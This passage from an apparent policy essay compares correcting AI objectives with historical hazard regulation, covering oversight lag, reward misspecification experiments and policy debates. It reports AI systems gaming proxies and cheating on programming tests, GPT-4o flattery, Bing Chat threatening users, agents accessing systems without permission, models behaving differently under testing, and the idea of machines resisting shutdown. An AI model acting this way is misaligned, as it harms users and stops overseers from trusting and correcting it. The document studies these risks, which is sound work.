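| Postponement of the first high-risk duties | 16 months | 4 | 2.5 |
| YouTube, from Zunger's proposal to the new rule | 2–3 years | 6–9 | 4–6 |
| Facebook, from the first surveys to wider tests | About 3 years | 9 | 6 |
| AI Act, from proposal to the first high-risk duties | 6.6 years | 20 | 12 |

Twenty doublings would multiply the time horizon by about a million. That figure is a reason to distrust long extrapolations, not a forecast. METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tests contain too few tasks that long. The shorter lags need less extrapolation, but even the median time to disclosure is more than half the doubling time at the faster rate.

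The time horizon is only a rough proxy for optimization speed (ε in the formal model). It measures what a model can do in tests, mostly on software tasks, but even a highly capable model changes very little if nobody uses it. Facebook's ranking software couldn't have completed any of METR's tasks, yet it determined what nearly three billion people saw. Optimization speed also depends on how many copies of a system are running, how many people use it and how much access people give it, and each of these can grow faster or slower than the time horizon.

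If harm did grow in step with capability, the earlier rule that damage equals the rate multiplied by the lag would be too optimistic. With harm starting at r a month and doubling every D months, the damage over a lag of T months is

r × (D ÷ 0.69) × (2^(T/D) − 1).

If the rate of harm doubles every four months (D = 4), a one-year lag allows as much harm as about 40 months at the initial rate, compared with 12 months if the rate stays constant. A two-year lag allows about 364 months' worth, so halving that lag would prevent almost nine-tenths of the harm. Nobody has shown that harm from AI grows this way, and the quick removal of the GPT-4o update shows that a developer can sometimes stop the harm before it grows much.

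### Harm that appears abruptly

An early set of experiments found that harm from a wrong proxy can arrive suddenly, without the smooth change that doublings suggest and that an overseer could follow. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and an old video game. For each simulation they defined a true score and one or more faulty proxies, nine in all. Some proxies gave part of the true score too little weight, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road network. The researchers trained AI systems of varying capability on the proxies and then checked the true score.

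In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten the average journey, but the proxy was the cars' average speed. Small models let a car merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models, given the same proxy, stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

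For five of the nine proxies, the true score fell as capability grew, abruptly in four cases. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating a visible trend won't catch every failure. An overseer who had tested only the small traffic models would have seen the proxy and the true score agree. In the speed condition, the safe radius r can shrink when a more capable system finds a strategy that a weaker one couldn't, even if the objective hasn't changed.

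The other four proxies did not cause this damage. In the video game, larger models flew better and did well on both scores. The simulations were also small, and the researchers chose the true scores themselves. In the COVID simulation, for instance, the larger model kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low by acting early. The researchers counted this as a failure because early restrictions are politically unpopular, but some public health officials might disagree with that judgment.

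Later experiments found both gradual and sudden failures. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large model in place of human judges and trained language models to score well with smaller models that imitated it. The large model's ratings rose, leveled off and then fell along smooth curves, a decline an overseer could anticipate. But in 2025 Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that when a model learned to cheat on programming tests, other kinds of misconduct increased sharply at the same point in training. They had given the model documents describing the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without them.

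GPT-4o may be a case outside the laboratory, since changes that had each looked harmless produced a sudden shift when OpenAI combined them. Abrupt failures may be easier to notice than gradual ones. OpenAI could tell within three days that the April update was worse than the previous version. A model that became slightly more flattering with each update might never have differed so noticeably from the version before it.

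### Failures that nobody noticed

All of these cases involve failures that somebody found and made public. The Facebook dates come from leaked documents, and many of the YouTube dates come from employees who talked to reporters. Other companies that rank posts by engagement may have had the same arguments without leaving any public record. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare access might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent its email.

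Counts of known agent incidents also vary by source. Manifold lists 59 from all companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites 80 from that company alone. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) describes notices sent to more than 100 organizations by September 26. An incident can affect several organizations, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that public reports miss many cases.

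Outsiders also can't reliably identify the causes of the incidents they know about. Companies fully disclosed the root cause of only 24% of the incidents on Manifold's list. For the rest, it is hard to tell whether the developer needs a better objective, stronger barriers or both, so it is also hard to tell whether it has fixed the right problem.

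## Whether the historical delays carry over to AI

Some people who write about AI policy expect the regulatory delays of industrial history to recur with a faster technology. Others think AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to learn from its failures, as they did with electricity and cars.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, treats the fossil-fuel industry as an AI system. In a Financial Times column reprinted by the NZ Herald, he says that society gave the industry the fixed objective of maximizing profit, and that it "has outwitted the rest of the human race". He argues that a corporation has human components but functions as a machine. If he is right, the history of regulation is more than an analogy, because it includes the results of actual attempts to correct powerful optimizers that were already running.

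Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls it a mistake to build machines around fixed objectives. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them, which goes further than revising objectives sooner.

### The case against waiting for proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring strong evidence of harm before regulating AI would repeat the delays seen in other industries. Policymakers never see a fair sample of the evidence, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Researchers also prefer effects they can measure easily, so they catch openly prejudiced answers more often than subtle differences in how a model describes different groups. A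 clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule. But they think thin evidence is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, such as requirements to register large models and report incidents, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

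Leaded gasoline supports this argument. In 1926 the government's committee asked for long-term research on the fuel. A rule requiring that research would have left the fuel on sale but might have shortened the recognition lag by decades.

Their comparison of rhetoric is less convincing. They print three unlabeled demands for more evidence and invite readers to guess the subject of each. The demands come from 1965 testimony about tobacco, a 1990 paper on climate change and a 2024 letter by members of Congress about AI. They are hard to tell apart, but people ask for evidence in much the same words whether or not a hazard is real.

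### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to arrive over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. If AI follows the same course, ε in the formal model will grow far more slowly than METR's time horizons.

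Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would entrust important work to a system with a badly flawed objective. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it such work. They favor resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong, over restricting who can build powerful AI. They reject policies based on the probability of an AI catastrophe because forecasters have no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate it.

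Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for failures that show up early and in small trials. CFCs passed all of the refrigerator makers' tests, and the harm appeared decades later. In 2026, AI agents entered other organizations' systems although no one had trusted them with access. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media is a hard case for their argument, because researchers still dispute its effects and regulators have been slow to act.

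Also, slow adoption limits only how fast new products spread. A company can almost immediately change a product that people already use, as Facebook did in 2018 when it altered how it ranked posts for existing users.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of research on AI risks, calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition, quoted in barnoldlaw (2026), acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The law firm Wiggin adds that acting early can also slow innovation. Russell, who opposes waiting, told AFP in February 2026 that governments were allowing companies to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026).

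Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and his colleagues want policy to produce evidence as well as use it. Casper and colleagues found the group's 2024 proposals too vague to act on. The group has since asked for specific measures, including testing before release, monitoring after it, more public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. Most of these are process rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor support similar ones. The two sides therefore agree that governments should start collecting evidence now, and disagree mainly about whether to restrict anything before harm appears.

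### Checking the model's assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising an incomplete objective leaves people better off if several assumptions hold. Most of those assumptions failed in the industrial cases.

| Assumption | Industrial hazards | AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer sees the omitted values | Rarely at first; asbestos inspectors saw harm from dust inhaled decades earlier | In part; logs record what a system did, but not all its effects on people |
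| The overseer can revise the objective at every interval | No; agreement on a rule often took decades | Developers can, sometimes within days; legislatures take years |
| Nobody resists | Companies sued over lead, asbestos and PFAS rules | Facebook put its own score ahead of a proposed fix; whether AI systems will resist is disputed |
| The optimizer wastes nothing | No; leaking PCBs benefited nobody | Unclear, since companies have fully explained few agent incidents |
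| Change is slow compared with revision | Slow enough to save the ozone layer and the peregrine, but not most of Asia's vultures | Unknown, because nobody has measured the safe distance r |

AI developers have a clear advantage over legislatures only in how quickly they can make revisions. Faster revision can't make up for a failure to observe harms, which was the most common failure in the historical cases.

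Revision could still end well despite these failures, because the assumptions are sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary for a good outcome. The ozone layer is recovering even though CFC makers resisted and nobody could measure the loss when governments first restricted CFCs. Those governments acted on Molina and Rowland's prediction, so a good theory of how AI systems fail could help as much as faster revision.

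### Copies, residues and baselines

Developers can restore an older version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and search old records for incidents they missed, whereas nobody could take back the lead already in city soil.

Developers lose much of their control over a model if they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then keep a copy. The stock of a banned chemical usually shrinks once production ends, but people can keep copying weights indefinitely. BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Outside researchers can study open weights and defenders can use them, and old models may matter less as better ones appear, but a harmful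 release still can't be reversed.

Harm to institutions is also harder to measure than chemical pollution. Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of software that ranks certain job applicants slightly lower every time. Each decision looks unremarkable, but together they can do as much harm as outright rejection. A rejected applicant carries no trace of the software comparable to the lead that stays in teeth and bones for years. Researchers also have no equivalent of the old museum eggshells that Ratcliffe could compare with new ones, because there is no collection of hiring decisions or political arguments from an otherwise identical world without AI.

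Elicitation also identifies limits to the comparison with chemicals. The number of chemicals to regulate is fairly limited, and the physics of radiation doesn't change. But a small adjustment to an AI model can make it much safer or more dangerous, so a test result may not apply to the next version. Limits on systems that produce text can also restrict free expression, a problem PCB regulators didn't face.

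### Whether a machine would accept correction

A company that fights a new rule has to act through people, some of whom may change sides. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco, helped organize its campaign of delay but later left and called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". An AI system has no employees of its own who might do the same.

Russell worries that a capable machine with a fixed objective would act in advance to stop people from interfering with it. He reports a mathematical result that suggests a solution. A machine that is unsure what people want never expects to lose by letting them switch it off, provided they know their own preferences and act on them.

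Let U be the value to people of something the machine plans to do. The machine can act, switch itself off (worth 0) or let a person decide. She allows the plan only if U is positive, so letting her decide is worth

E[max{U, 0}] ≥ max{E[U], 0},

where E is the machine's average over what it thinks people might want. Suppose it gives a plan a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 1 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 7. This is the same reasoning that gives undeveloped land its option value.

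The advantage disappears when the machine becomes certain. If it is sure that the plan is worth 10, it expects to gain nothing by asking. The result also depends on the person's ability to recognize a bad plan. If her decision is no better than a coin toss, letting her decide is worth only 0.5, so a machine that knows this would do better to act without asking. People were in that position with asbestos for decades. Russell's design therefore helps most with values that people know about but haven't written down, and least with harm that nobody has noticed.

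Developers have not adopted the design widely, either. In 2022 Russell wrote that almost all AI systems still followed the standard approach. He has since said that AI has become capable enough to achieve its objectives, whatever they are, according to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*.

A system could also undermine correction without openly resisting it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that systems can change their behavior depending on the context they detect, which makes safety testing harder. This would violate the formal model's assumption that the overseer sees the true state of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important but ordinary engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect it. Industrial history does little to settle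 this disagreement, because chemicals don't behave differently when inspectors are watching.

### Rules that come too early

Harmful rules can last as long as harmful products. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, uses Britain's Red Flag Acts as an example of regulation that did unintended harm. From 1865 the law required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles on public roads. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, 31 years later.

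The note's main subject is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If the cost fell at a steady rate, training a model just above the computing threshold would have cost less than $100 million after about 16 months, and the bill would not have covered it. The bill would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027, but not lower the cost threshold. The legislature would have had to pass another law to do that.

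Narayanan and Kapoor warn that early rules can also lock in the wrong categories. A law that labels all hiring software high-risk treats a program that rejects applicants like one that converts scanned résumés into text. Licensing the developers of powerful models could leave a few companies in control, and a weakness in their models could then affect every product that uses them.

Process rules carry less of this risk. If a registration threshold is badly chosen, some companies will file unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues call that burden practically negligible, which may be true of registration but is less obvious for independent risk assessments, especially at a small company. They also argue that if disclosure leads to tougher laws, as some fear, it will be because lawmakers found the information persuasive.

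### Industry influence over research and law

AI companies are closer to the research on their products than most chemical makers were. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An earlier study cited by Casper and colleagues found that a large majority of computer science faculty had worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

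Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 signers of the Bommasani group's 2024 article held company positions that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta. When most of the group wrote together again in 2025, they listed such interests. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to read a policy proposal skeptically, but they don't show that it is wrong. None of this establishes that AI companies have suppressed or distorted findings as the lead and asbestos industries did.

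The influence of technology firms and trade associations on legislation is easier to trace. An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as those above the computing threshold, so the law would have gone out of date more slowly. According to the 2026 law review note, legislators removed that clause under pressure from these groups. The groups lobbied openly against a rule rather than trying to cast doubt on a scientific finding, but the bill still lost the part that would have adapted to new evidence.

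Elicitation warns that influence can also work less visibly, through the assumptions experts use when data are missing. For decades, American regulators assumed that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. In May 2025 a presidential order told the nuclear regulator to reconsider that assumption and adopt limits below which exposure counts as safe. The order cited no supporting evidence. It was one of four meant to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to power AI data centers. Elicitation doesn't show that AI companies asked for this change, but the case illustrates how a government can reach a different conclusion without disputing any study. The choice of test could likewise change whether a developer judges a model safe to release.

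Unlike DuPont, AI companies have published some unwelcome findings about their own products. BISI reports that in 2025 major developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This is closer to the rule Touart proposed for leaded gasoline than to Kehoe's. But the companies made these decisions themselves and can reverse them.

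Companies also have a legal reason not to look too closely for flaws in their products. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. They conclude that governments have to require documentation, because voluntary disclosure favors companies that write little down.

### Remedies from earlier hazards

AI already has a standing assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition and had full control over its contents, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report plays a similar role to the Montreal Protocol's expert panels, but those panels inform reviews that the treaty requires. The AI report doesn't recommend specific policies, and no treaty obliges governments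 to reconsider their rules when it appears.

Rules agreed in advance could shorten the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the curbs on trading that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices. These include circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a large enough drop. Like Friedman's automatic tax changes, they take effect without anyone having to recognize a crisis first. A comparable rule for AI could suspend a system's access to outside networks after a specified kind of incident, but it would work only for failures that people had defined beforehand.

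Testing before release would catch some failures, but like safety tests on the wrong species of fish, it can miss harm that occurs in actual use. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One signal it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Staged deployment would have exposed this error at a few hospitals first. Self-driving cars have been developed this way for over two decades, with each stage limited by what was safe. Staged deployment is slow, and it protects people only from harm that appears before the next stage begins.

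Liability makes companies pay for harm without requiring regulators to predict it. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (2023) finds that American law on software liability remains poorly defined, and that companies settle many disputes through user agreements and private contracts. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to identify, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel, not the company. Proving the cause would be even harder for a diffuse harm, such as lower trust in the news. The C8 settlement suggests that one way around this is for a company to pay for independent research and for both sides to agree beforehand to accept the result.

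Independent monitoring found the illegal CFC-11 that national reports had missed. Similar monitoring of AI would require access that companies currently control, since their terms of service often let them ban researchers who deliberately break a model's safeguards to test it. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for such work. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures for gathering evidence, including whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and the United States only one, a government institute for studying AI.

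American aviation has a reporting system that might suit AI. Airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, which shares them without names so that companies don't have to fear lawsuits or bad publicity. CSIS credits the system with making flying significantly safer. A federal program for sharing information about cyberattacks was less successful. Many companies joined, but a 2020 inspection found that few had shared anything useful.
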